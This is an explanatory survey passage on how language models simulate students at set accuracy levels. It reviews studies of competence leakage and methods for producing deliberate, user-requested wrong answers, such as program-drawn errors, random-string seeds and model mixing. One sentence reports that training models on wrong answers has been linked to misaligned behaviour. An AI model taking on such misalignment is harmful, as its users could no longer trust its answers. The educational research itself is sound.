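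### How models play a typical pupil

Many prompts describe a typical pupil of a certain age rather than an individual like Anna or Ben. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models in that role with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. The pupils read short texts and each answered about 30 questions from a pool of 750. The questions were multiple choice, true or false, or lists of boxes to tick. The researchers split the pupils into two halves by class. The half that the models were meant to simulate got 68.7% of its answers right. The other half got 66.1%, which gives an idea of how much two groups of real pupils differ.

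For each of the 1,198 pupils in the target half, a model answered the same questions as the pupil. Each prompt contained the text, one question, and an instruction to answer as a typical 10–11-year-old in Norway would, with a warning that the student might not always be right.

| Who answered | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real pupils | 68.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% |
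| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% |

The pupils' error rate was 31%, while the models' ranged from 1.5% to 4.4%. This is competence leakage, where a model simulating a weaker person answers with its own ability. The more capable of the two OpenAI models was further from the pupils, and so was the more capable of the two Google models. Writing the whole prompt in Norwegian made almost no difference for the two models tested that way.

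Balog and Bakken also compared how widely scores varied from pupil to pupil. Random guessing averaged only 37.8%, but it came closer to the real spread than any of the models did. This comparison is a little unfair to the models because every simulated pupil had the same description. Even a perfect imitation of one typical child, repeated 1,198 times, would lack the differences in ability found in a real group, so the averages are better evidence of leakage.

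The word "typical" may explain part of the gap. On the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, success rates clustered between 70% and 80%. If 75% of pupils get a question right, the typical answer to it is the correct one. Suppose a quiz has 90 questions that pupils miss 25% of the time and 10 that they miss 80% of the time. The pupils' error rate is 30.5%, but a model that gave the more common result on each question would miss only the 10 harder ones, an error rate of 10%. The same thing happens when models flip a biased coin and turn odds of 75 to 25 into 100 to 0.

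Balog and Bakken did not test this explanation, and it can't account for everything they found. One of their other prompts described a weaker pupil and stated the pupil's score, but one model still got nearly everything right.

### Three ways to bring the score down

That prompt, one of three alternatives to the plain role, combined a role with a rate. It described a below-average reader who gets about two out of three questions right ("roughly 65–70% accuracy") and makes realistic mistakes on the harder ones.

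The second alternative left the prompt alone and changed the answers afterwards. A program turned each correct answer into a wrong one with a fixed probability, chosen so that the average would match the pupils'. If a is the model's accuracy and a* is the pupils', that probability is:

(a − a*) / a

For Llama, the deliberate share, q, is (96.6 − 68.7) / 96.6, or about 29%, if the deliberate error rate is 100%. A program can guarantee that rate because it has the right answers.

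The third alternative limited how much of the text the model could use. In one version, the model read the text, wrote down at most four facts, and then had to answer from those facts without seeing the text again. In the other version, the model saw the question first and picked out at most two facts that seemed relevant. The researchers based these limits on studies of human working memory, which suggest that adults can hold about four items at once, and did not tune them to the pupils' scores.

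The table shows results for the two models tested on all three alternatives. The gap is the distance in percentage points from the real pupils' average accuracy. The match on difficulty is the correlation, across questions, between the shares of simulated and real pupils who answered correctly.

| Method | Gap, Llama 3.3 70B | Gap, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Match on difficulty, Llama | Match on difficulty, Gemini |
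|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pupil | 27.9 | 28.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Below-average pupil with a stated score | 27.7 | 7.3 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Random flipping | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Four facts from the text | 3.7 | 3.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two facts chosen for the question | 23.8 | 23.8 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The request for a below-average pupil had little effect on Llama. Gemini came within 7.3 points of the pupils' average, and its mistakes fell a little more often on questions that the pupils also found hard. This is a rare case of a model moving most of the way to a stated rate when it answers each question in a separate call. The rate may not explain all of the change, because the prompt also included a description of a weaker pupil and an instruction to make mistakes on harder questions. But Gemini had scored 97.2% with the plain role, so the added wording made a large difference.

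Random flipping got the number of errors almost exactly right. The program ignored the content of the questions, so it could not add errors where pupils would make them. A second measure, which compares only the order of the questions from easiest to hardest, fell to 0.07 for Llama and 0.09 for Gemini. The correlations in the table are higher, perhaps because the few questions that were difficult for the models still stood out.

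The four-fact limit brought the average score close to the pupils' without using their scores. It also narrowed the gap for the other four models, to between 9 and 13 points. It worked best on questions that asked pupils to find information in the text, where Llama and Gemini were about 2 points from the pupils' average. On questions that required interpretation or reflection, Llama was 17 points away and Gemini was 10.

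Balog and Bakken argue that matching the average is not enough, and the difficulty figures support them. Flipping did nearly as well as the four-fact limit on the spread of scores. The limit's advantage is a modest one, in which questions the model misses. A different half of the real pupils correlated with the target half at 0.90, while no method in the table exceeded 0.46. Random guessing scored 0.41, probably because a guess succeeds more often on a true-or-false question than on a list of boxes to tick, and the pupils also found the boxes hardest.

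The choice of facts hardly mattered. When the researchers had the model list twelve facts and kept four at random, the results were about as good as when the model chose its own four. Allowing more facts moved the scores away from the pupils', so the limit can be used to adjust the error rate, though not to set a specific percentage. Under the same limit, some models also scored closer to the pupils than others did.

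The method suits reading tests because the researchers could take the text away. Limiting the prompt doesn't remove facts stored in the model's weights, such as the capital of Australia. Balog and Bakken claim only that restricting the amount of information makes the scores more realistic. The model still picks its facts expertly and records them accurately, so they don't claim that it reads or forgets as a child does.

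### Other ages and other exams

A plain role sometimes lowers a model's score, and it can lower it too far. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested 11 models on 489 multiple-choice maths and reading questions from a national assessment in the United States for grades 4, 8 and 12. Each model answered the questions once without a role and once as an average student in the matching grade.

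The researchers placed models and students on one scale with a Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing tests. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and the chance of a right answer is:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

The average student, at the 50th percentile, has an ability of 0. If 70% of students get a question right, its difficulty is about −0.85. A model at the 98th percentile has an ability of about 2, so it would get that question right about 95% of the time.

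The table gives percentiles for some of the models on two of the six tests. A model that imitated the average student perfectly would score at the 50th percentile.

| Model | Grade 4 reading, no role | Grade 4 reading, with role | Grade 8 maths, no role | Grade 8 maths, with role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 99.3 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 98.0 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 99.9 | 24.5 | 99.7 | 93.6 |
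| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.7 | 61.8 | 70.8 | 11.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.3 | 67.9 | 43.5 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.2 | 5.2 | 99.3 | 22.5 |

The role had almost no effect on o3-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen2.5 7B overshot so far in reading that it scored about as well as random guessing, at the 4th percentile. GPT-3.5 Turbo moved closer to the average student in reading but fell far below that level in maths. LearnLM, which Google had tuned for teaching, was no more reliable than the general models. Mistral 7B was weak enough to be close to the average in maths even without a role.

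Averaged over all 11 models, the role brought scores closer to the 50th percentile on every test. In grade 4 maths, for example, the average distance fell from 40.5 percentile points to 27.5. But no combination of model and prompt worked for all grades and both subjects, so a user would need to check the role against real students' results before relying on it.

Srivatsa and colleagues tried three versions of the role, and the most detailed one changed scores the most. In that version, the model had to decide first whether an average student would be likely to get the question right, and then give either the right answer or that student's most likely wrong one. This is a clear rule for each question, but choosing the more likely result every time can distort the overall score. If the average student has a 70% chance of getting each question right, a model that follows the rule correctly will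 get a perfect score.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found even smaller effects with roles defined by ability instead of age. They gave 21 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and both parts of the SAT, a college admission test. Each model answered without a role and then as a weak, an average and a strong student. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point.

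The weak-student role lowered accuracy in just over half of the 84 pairings of a model with an exam. Accuracy fell in 47, stayed the same in 2 and rose in 35. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on all four exams with the role than without it. GPT-5's accuracy on the SAT maths questions fell only from 92.4% to 91.4%, which is one extra mistake in every hundred answers.

Li and colleagues deliberately said little about what a weak student is like, to see how the models would interpret the phrase. Their result therefore shows how a vague role performs, but not whether a more detailed one would do better.

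### Why the model's own ability shows through

Li and colleagues attribute leakage to what they call the curse of knowledge. A capable model already has the right answer, and its training rewards correct answers strongly enough to outweigh an instruction to play someone weaker. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* that a model can't unlearn a method on request, so expert knowledge still shapes its reasoning when it plays a beginner. Its mistakes tend to be small departures from an expert solution, unlike those of someone who never learned the method.

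A model that can't forget on request may still be able to leave knowledge unused, as the chess model Maia-2 did at low skill settings. But Maia-2 was trained to match weak players' moves, while language models are usually trained to favour right answers. Leakage may therefore result more from training than from a permanent limit, although none of the studies of simulated students tested the cause directly.

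A model may also fail because it can't predict which questions a student would miss. Li and colleagues showed models each question with its correct answer and had them estimate its difficulty. The rank correlation between these estimates and results from real test-takers averaged 0.28 over all models and exams, and only 0.13 on the medical exam. GPT-4.1 did best with an average of 0.44, compared with 0.34 for the newer GPT-5.

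A model also can't use its own difficulties as a guide to what people find hard. Li and colleagues found that more than 90% of the models could solve 70% of the third of medical questions that people found hardest. On the SAT maths questions, the figure was 32%. The models' estimates agreed with one another more than with the human results, so asking a second model would probably not help much.

A more detailed role should help a model that can give wrong answers when asked but gives them on different questions than a student would. It may do little for a model that can identify the questions a student would miss but can't avoid answering them correctly.

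### Listing what the pupil doesn't know

Yuan and colleagues argue that a simulated student needs an explicit list of what it knows, what it lacks and how its mistakes arise. They propose that researchers label each simulation by how much of this they have specified. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | What the designer specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing | "Answer as a typical fifth-grader" |
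| E1 | A fixed set of skills or errors | A pupil who has forgotten fractions |
| E2 | Skills that change with progress through a course | A pupil who has finished lesson 12 |
| E3 | Stable misconceptions that cause the errors | Ben, who adds the tops and bottoms of fractions |
| E4 | A state learned from or fitted to real students' data | A simulator fitted to a school's answer records |

They also set three requirements. The simulated student should make its particular mistake on every question where it applies. Its answers and explanations should fit the stated gaps and stay stable during a conversation. It should perform normally on everything else. For Ben, this means always giving 2/6 for 1/2 + 1/4, explaining it by his rule, and getting the other seven questions right.

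Yuan and colleagues ran no experiments. The best evidence for their proposal comes from *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, where models came close to the requested profiles of retained and forgotten skills when the prompt combined instructions with examples. The study covered all 16 combinations of four Grade 4 skills and all 8 combinations of three Grade 5 skills, with 100 questions per grade.

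Some models were much better than others at suppressing a skill. Claude's accuracy on forgotten skills was 7.6% of its normal level in Grade 4 and 16.2% in Grade 5. It got every Grade 4 fraction question wrong when fractions were on the forgotten list. GPT-4o still answered 38% of those questions correctly, and 31% of the Grade 5 fraction questions. DeepSeek retained more of all three Grade 5 skills than Claude did, despite being strong at maths. The hardest skill to suppress varied by model.

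Forgetting one skill lowered accuracy on the others only slightly, if at all. Across simulated students, the correlations between accuracy on different skills were about −0.10 in Grade 4 and between −0.10 and −0.24 in Grade 5. If the role had simply made the model worse at maths in general, accuracy on all the skills would have fallen together and the correlations would have been clearly positive.

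However, Claude also made mistakes on the skills it was supposed to keep. In one profile, it was meant to keep measurement and algebra but forget fractions and place value, and it scored 85% and 79% on the first two. If it got 92% of the other half wrong, its overall error rate would have been about 55% instead of the 50% that the profile implied. Ordinary mistakes raise the total in the same way when a model errs on purpose at a stated rate.

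The study only partly supports the idea that roles work once the user has specified the gaps. Prompts that listed the same gaps but gave no examples failed. The instructions also explicitly told the models to make consistent mistakes on the forgotten skills, so the models still had to be wrong on purpose while playing the role.

The multiple-choice test also couldn't show whether the model made the mistakes that a pupil who had forgotten fractions would make, because any wrong option counted as forgetting. The profiles did not describe misconceptions, so they reach only level E1 in Yuan and colleagues' scheme.

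### Keeping a misconception when a teacher objects

A pupil with a misconception should hold on to it until someone addresses it. Suppose a pupil works out 82 − 25 as 63 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. The pupil might change their mind if a teacher explains borrowing. If the teacher only says the answer is wrong, or warns about an unrelated mistake, the pupil should usually ask a question, repeat the answer, or give a different wrong one.

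In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) tested this on seven models. Each model played a student who had already given a wrong answer, then received one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception from the same area of maths, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. The researchers measured how often the model then switched to the correct answer.

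They combined the three rates into a Selective Flip Score, where T, M and G are the shares of correct answers after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback:

score = T − (M + G) / 2

A student who corrected the mistake only after targeted feedback would score 1, and one who responded the same way to all three would score 0. The results below come from arithmetic problems with the simplest prompt.

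| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

Almost any objection prompted the models to solve the problem properly. Models that were better at finding the answer without guidance tended to score lower, which again links leakage to ability. In one case, a reasoning version of Qwen3 received misaligned feedback but still corrected itself using the same point about absolute values that the targeted feedback would have contained, so it had evidently worked out the solution itself.

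A weakness of the test is that the prompt gave the model the wrong answer but did not name the misconception, so a model that couldn't infer the faulty rule from that one answer had no rule to follow. Do and colleagues partly addressed this in a second experiment, where the model first explained the reasoning behind its wrong answer. Several of the stronger models gave coherent explanations that fitted the intended misconception, then abandoned the misconception as soon as they received feedback. Telling the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant to their reasoning didn't help much. The experiments don't show what would happen if the prompt stated the rule and told the model to keep it.

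This failure may not matter in a quiz with no feedback, but in a tutoring session it would ruin any intended error rate. A simulated pupil might begin with the mistakes the teacher asked for, but after a single "that's not right", most of these models would correct themselves more than 90% of the time. A teacher practising on such a pupil would also learn, wrongly, that any feedback works. Further training on examples of selective correction raised the score by as much as 0.555, so language models can learn this behaviour, even though prompts failed to produce it.

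### The kind of error and the number of errors

A bare role, such as "a typical fifth-grader" or "a weak student", does not reliably control how many errors a model makes or what kind. Capable models mostly answer as they would without the role, and some weaker ones make too many errors. Stating a rate can help more than the role does in controlling the number of errors, judging by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's response to the below-average pupil with a stated score, but Llama's response to the same prompt shows that this depends on the model. Balog and Bakken did not test the rate without the role, so their study can't fully separate the effects of the two.

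A role with listed gaps is better at the kind of error, at least in the sense of which questions the model misses. It can also give some control over the number, because the user can decide how many questions test the missing skill. Suppose a model gets 92% of the questions on a forgotten skill wrong and 8% of all other questions wrong. In a quiz of 100 questions with 25 on fractions, a pupil who has forgotten fractions would make about 29 mistakes. For a total of 20, the teacher should include about 14 fraction questions:

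(20 − 8) / (92 − 8) = 14.3%

This is the same formula as for the deliberate share, but the teacher chooses the questions by writing the quiz, so the model doesn't have to choose at random or keep count. The teacher still needs to measure both error rates first, and must mark some answers by hand if it matters that the mistakes look like a real child's.

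## What does produce a chosen error rate?

A teacher who writes a quiz can set the number of mistakes by deciding how many questions test a missing skill. For a quiz that already exists, a short program can choose which questions the model should get wrong. The model then only has to follow an instruction about one question at a time.

### Letting a program choose the questions

The user starts with a trial set of questions with known answers. The model answers them twice, first trying to be right and then trying to be wrong, and its error rates on the two attempts are e0 and e1. The user then calculates the deliberate share, q, from the formula. For each question in the real quiz, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below q, the program tells the model to answer wrongly. Otherwise, it asks for a correct answer. Each question goes in a separate call, so earlier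 mistakes can't influence later answers.

Suppose the trial set has 200 questions, and the model gets 16 wrong when asked to answer correctly and 190 wrong when asked to answer incorrectly. Then e0 is 8%, e1 is 95%, and a target error rate of 20% needs a q of 13.8%. In a quiz of 1,000 questions, the program would pick about 138 for the model to answer incorrectly.

The program makes the random choices that models make badly. Its draws also have nothing to do with difficulty, which is what the formula assumes. What remains is the uncertainty in the trial, which moves the achieved rate by:

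E − t = (1 − q)(true e0 − measured e0) + q(true e1 − measured e1)

With 200 questions, the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points for e0 and 1.5 for e1. After weighting, these errors move the result by about 1.7 and 0.2 points. For a low target, most of the trial questions are therefore better used to measure e0.

A single quiz can also miss the target by chance. If the program picks exactly 14 questions in 100 at random, instead of making a separate draw for each, the usual range narrows from 12–28 errors to about 15–25. Most of the remaining variation comes from the model's ordinary mistakes.

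A change of questions moves the error rate further from its target. If the real quiz is harder than the trial and e0 rises to 17%, the same q gives an error rate of about 28%. The wrong answers may also contain disclaimers or hints, which a program can't prevent by choosing which questions get wrong answers.

If the program has an answer key for the whole quiz, it can also decide the answers, as in Balog and Bakken's random flipping. It can then reach targets below the base error rate by correcting the model's ordinary mistakes. But the errors still fall at random instead of where real pupils would make them.

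### Placing the errors by skill

If the user knows how often real pupils miss each question, the program can use a different q for each one. With the same e0 and e1, a question that 40% of pupils miss needs a q of 36.8%, and one that 10% miss needs 2.3%. This controls the average error rate and roughly matches each question's difficulty, as long as the model's own error rates don't vary much between questions. It doesn't give any one simulated pupil a consistent weakness.

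An, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned errors by skill in *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*. They divided an algebra textbook into 864 small pieces of knowledge, such as a definition or one step of a procedure, and listed the pieces needed to solve each of 379 multiple-choice SAT algebra questions. They represented each simulated student as a list of 864 probabilities, one for each piece, which they call a Stochastic Student Knowledge Graph.

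For each question, a program draws whether the student knows each required piece. A student who knows a piece still has a 5% chance of a careless slip. One failed step makes the whole answer wrong, although in the final version a forgotten definition doesn't count. If the student has a probability m of knowing each of k steps that count, the chance that all of them succeed is:

(0.95 × m)^k

With m at 60%, this is 57% for one step and 19% for three. A language model writes an explanation in the student's voice only after the program has chosen the answer. The answer in the explanation matched the program's in all 1,895 combinations of question and student. Giving the model a wrong answer to explain therefore seems to avoid the shortfall that occurs when the model has to invent one.

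The researchers compared their method with several prompts, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table includes results for a plain description of the student and for the prompt that lowered scores most, which listed the student's skills and had the model predict the student's answer as a teacher would. The last column shows results for a program that made about as many errors as the knowledge graph, but on random questions.

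| Simulated student | Description only | Teacher's prediction | Knowledge graph | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-expert | 100% | 100% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| Average | 99.7% | 89.4% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Struggling | 96.8% | 86.5% | 44.1% | 44.6% |
| Weak on early material | 100% | 91.2% | 48.5% | 47.5% |
| Weak on later material | 100% | 97.6% | 59.9% | 60.2% |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so accuracy cannot distinguish a student with particular gaps from one who errs at random, but the placement of the errors can. For the student weak on early material, the knowledge graph gave an error rate 21.7 percentage points higher on the weak skill than on the others. The difference was 6.2 points with random placement and at most 1 point with any of the prompts.

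A user can't type a target rate into this system. The struggling student had only a 10% to 30% chance of knowing each piece of knowledge, yet got 44.1% of the questions right. To reach 80%, a user would have to adjust the probabilities and count the results. This would take little computation, because the program can simulate thousands of quizzes without calling the language model.

The evidence that the errors are realistic is weaker. The program puts errors on weak skills by design, so finding them there mainly confirms that it works as intended. An and colleagues did not compare the results with real students' answers. Because every counted step must succeed, errors are also more likely on questions with more steps. This is why the student who was weak on later material did worst on questions that mixed early and later topics.

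The system can match a failed step to the wrong option it would produce, but it did so in only 19 of the 1,895 cases. Building the graph also takes a lot of human checking, and every new question needs its own list of required knowledge.

### Drawing lots inside the prompt

Someone using an ordinary chat window may not have a program to make the draw. In *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025), the model makes the draw itself. The prompt tells it to write a random string of characters, then use that string to choose among the options with the stated probabilities.

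The model works out its own way of turning the string into a choice. One common method is to add up the numerical codes of the characters, divide the sum by the number of outcomes and keep the remainder. Suppose a model has to make an error one time in five and writes "k7Qz9mT4". The character codes add up to 667, and dividing by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. If the rule is to make an error only when the remainder is 0, the model answers this question honestly.

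A string should work better than the single random number that GPT-4o failed to pick fairly, because it combines many small choices and a bias in any one character matters less. Misaki and Akiba derived a limit on the remaining bias for strings whose characters are independent. If d measures how far each character's remainder is from an even spread, n is the number of characters and M is the number of outcomes (assumed to be prime), then:

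bias ≤ (√(M − 1) / 2) × (2d)^n

With five outcomes and a d of 0.3, the limit is 13% for four characters and 0.6% for ten. If d is above one half, longer strings give no such guarantee. Characters in a model's string are rarely independent, but a second proof allows some correlation between them if a more complex method is used to turn the string into a choice.

The experiment tested five models with repeated separate calls. The table shows Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, multiplied by 1,000. A perfect match scores 0.

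| Model | Uneven choice of two, plain prompt | Uneven choice of two, with string | Uneven choice of nine, plain prompt | Uneven choice of nine, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117 | 10 | 290 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111 | 4 | 297 | 45 |
| o4-mini-high | 86 | 13 | 62 | 19 |
| QwQ-32B | 110 | 2 | 261 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 2 | 138 | 18 |

GPT-4o's score of 117 is exactly what a model would get on a 70/30 target by always returning the likelier option. If 70/30 was the target, GPT-4o missed it by about 12 percentage points with the string, and DeepSeek-R1 by about 5. The string brought the choices much closer to the stated odds, but several models still missed by more than a careful user would want. On a fair choice between two options, QwQ-32B did slightly worse with the string, though the difference was smaller than the usual variation between runs.

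In these tests the model chose among listed options, so they don't show how well the method works for deliberate errors. A user would also need to give the model q instead of the target rate, to allow for its ordinary mistakes. Unless the software hides the model's reasoning, the string and the decision will appear above each answer and reveal whether it is deliberately wrong.

### Modelling uncertainty instead of asking for errors

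A simulator can also produce wrong answers without being told to be wrong. *KNOWLEDGEGAIN* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) uses simulated readers to estimate how much people learn from science news. The researchers had 30 undergraduates answer questions on 30 research topics before and after reading about them. Each question had an "I don't know" option. The researchers then added features to a simulated reader one at a time and compared its answers with the students'.

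| Simulated reader | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Adding a mixture of reader types | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Adding a memory limit | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |
| Adding an "I don't know" option | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% |
| Adding stated probabilities | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Real students | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |

The share of correct answers fell at every step, but adding the "I don't know" option also cut wrong answers from 22.4% to 8.5%, because the model declined many questions instead of guessing. A user who looked only at accuracy would think this step had made the model more error-prone.

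In the last step, the model wrote a probability for each option, and the procedure drew one answer at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the model gives the right option 50%, two wrong options 20% each and "I don't know" 10%. Always picking the most probable option would give the right answer every time, while drawing at random would give a wrong answer 40% of the time. The method relies on models being better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it.

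Even then, the simulated readers made too few mistakes. They got about 45% of the questions they attempted wrong, compared with 54% for the students. The researchers had also tuned the simulator to answers from the same study, so the close match in accuracy may not carry over to other readers. The mismatch was much larger on individual questions than in the totals, and the simulator only weakly predicted which topics people would learn most about.

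*HACHIMI-II* models one learner at a time. It uses a large Qwen model with a series of prompts and fixed rules, so it needs no training. The model reads a learner's answers to 20 or 30 earlier questions and describes the learner in the third person. For each new question, it predicts whether the learner will go wrong, and at which step. Fixed rules turn that prediction into constraints on the answer, such as including a particular mistake. The model then writes the answer, and the system checks it against the constraints.

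In one maths problem, a student walks 300 metres at 10 metres per minute and returns at 15. The average speed is 12, because the slower half takes longer. The model predicted that the learner would average the two speeds and answered 12.5. The real learner also got the question wrong, but three comparison methods that asked the model to play a student all gave the correct answer, 12.

The table compares average accuracy on three sets of school questions. The last two columns show how often the simulator and the real learner were both right or both wrong on a question, and how often that would happen if they had the accuracies shown but made errors independently.

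| Question set | Real learners | *HACHIMI-II* | Without the prediction step | Outcomes matched | Expected match by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XES3G5M, Chinese maths | 83.1% | 82.8% | 90.5% | 75% | 72% |
| Eedi, maths | 57.4% | 59.3% | 64.2% | 61% | 51% |
| ENEM, Brazilian science exam | 39.4% | 38.4% | 80.2% | 63% | 52% |

The simulator's averages are within two points of the real ones on all three datasets. But on XES3G5M, it matched individual outcomes only slightly more often than chance, while a program that answered every question correctly would have matched 83% of them. Matching the average is therefore much easier than predicting a learner's individual mistakes.

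The comparison methods gave nearly every learner the same accuracy. On the Brazilian exam, one method that received the same learner descriptions as *HACHIMI-II* gave the weakest third 78% and the strongest 82%, while the real figures were 22% and 61%. *HACHIMI-II* gave 15% and 68%, a gap of 53 points instead of the real 39. The descriptions were therefore not enough without the prediction step. An and colleagues similarly found that prompting a model to predict a student's answers lowered scores more than prompting it to be the student.

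The simulator's error counts were less accurate in tutoring conversations. It made about 14% fewer errors than the real learners in one set of dialogues and more than twice as many in the other. In the second set, only about a third of its errors came at points where the real learner had also made one.

The error rate in this method comes from the learner's record, so a user can't request a rate such as 20%. Supplying an invented record with 20% wrong answers might work, but the experiments used only real records.

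### Changing the probabilities themselves

Access to a model's internal scores allows more direct control. Maia-2, the chess model, takes a skill rating as an input, and *PS²* does something similar for language models by mixing a strong model with a weak one. The strong model is an ordinary Llama model, and the weak one is a smaller Llama model fine-tuned on wrong solutions written by GPT-4o. Some of these solutions contain conceptual errors, and others contain procedural ones.

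At each step, both models score every possible next token. The system averages the scores using a mixing ratio, p, and picks the next token from the result:

mixed score = (1 − p) × weak model's score + p × strong model's score

Suppose a question comes down to one token with two candidates. The strong model scores the right one 3 nats higher, and the weak model scores the wrong one 1 nat higher. With weight p on the strong model and 1 − p on the weak model, the mixed gap in favour of the right answer is 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1.

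| Mixing ratio (p) | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.75 | 88% |
| 1 | 95% |

The chance changes gradually with p, without the sudden jump that appears when a prompt states a percentage. The same p gives different chances on different questions, so the researchers choose p by trial. They run the mixture on marked questions at several evenly spaced values of p and keep the value whose score is closest to the target. They need target scores for this, but not real students' individual answers.

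On maths questions from Eedi, accuracy rose with each level of ability, whether there were three, five or seven levels. With prompts, students at a supposedly lower level sometimes scored higher than those at the level above. The simulated students' scores were also a better guide than prompting to which questions real students found hard. The correlation was 0.44 with the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.38 with the best prompt.

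These results show that the setting puts simulated students in the right order, but not that it hits a target exactly. The paper also includes a proof that the mixture changes steadily with p, but the proof is about distance from the strong model's probabilities, not accuracy. The direction given in the proof is also wrong, since that distance shrinks as p rises. A user would need to check the chosen setting on new questions.

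The method requires the full scores from both models, which a chat window doesn't provide. It also involves training on wrong answers, a practice that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues linked to misaligned behaviour, although *PS²* trains only the smaller model this way.

Training can also raise a model's accuracy to a requested level. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this by leaving out facts it was unsure of. The model wrote short biographies under instructions such as to include only information it was 80% confident in.

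To build training examples, the researchers had Mistral-7B write a biography and used GPT-4 to split it into separate claims. They scored each claim by the probability Mistral assigned to its being true. They then removed the lowest-scoring claims until the share of correct ones, checked against Wikipedia, reached the requested level. If a biography has ten claims and six are correct, removing three false ones raises its accuracy from 60% to 86%. But if the false claims score higher than the true ones, this method removes the true ones first.

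They fine-tuned Mistral on 3,302 examples made this way and tested it on biographies of 183 other people. The table shows the share that met each level.

| Required accuracy | No instruction | Instruction only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| At least 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

The instruction alone had no useful effect, and even after training, most biographies missed the requested level. The target is also a minimum, so a biography with no errors satisfies a request for 80% accuracy. This makes the method unsuitable for producing an exact error rate.

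Its approach could still help with targets below the base error rate. A model that can't score 80% on a full quiz might do so on the questions it chooses to answer, if it is reliably more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A program could then add deliberate errors to raise the error rate to exactly the target. The drawback is that some questions would go unanswered.

### Rates, patterns and new questions

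The methods need different kinds of data and control different things, so the best choice depends on whether the user cares about how many mistakes the model makes or about whether a particular kind of person would plausibly make them.

| Method | Average error rate | Pattern of errors | Data needed | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that draws the questions | Close to the target if the trial is accurate | Random | Marked trial questions | Measure e0 and e1 again if the difficulty changes |
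| Knowledge graph from An and colleagues | Set indirectly, through the student's knowledge | Follows listed gaps | Hand-checked map of the subject | Each one needs its own map |
| Random string from Misaki and Akiba | Untested for errors | Random if the draws are good | Trial questions to find q | The drawing method still applies, but q may change |
| Stated probabilities from Soós and colleagues | 31% wrong, compared with 41% for people | Poor match on single questions | People's answers, for tuning | Untested on a separate group of readers |
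| *HACHIMI-II* | Within two points on quizzes, unreliable in dialogue | Partly matches each learner | 20 to 30 past answers per learner | Tested on questions outside the learner's record |
| Mixed models in *PS²* | Closest of the settings tried | Imitates two general kinds of student error | Marked questions, target scores and wrong solutions for training | Scores may shift with difficulty |
| Fact removal from Gong and colleagues | Sets only a minimum accuracy, often missed | Leaves only unintended errors | Text with facts that can be checked | Tested on new people, with limited success |

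Harder questions raise the error rate in both methods, but for different reasons. The program that draws the questions adds a fixed share of deliberate errors, but the model makes more ordinary mistakes on a harder quiz, which raises the total until a new trial corrects it. In the knowledge graph, a harder question has more steps that can fail, so the error rate rises as it would for a real student. This rise is right for a simulated pupil but wrong if the user wants a 20% error rate on every quiz.
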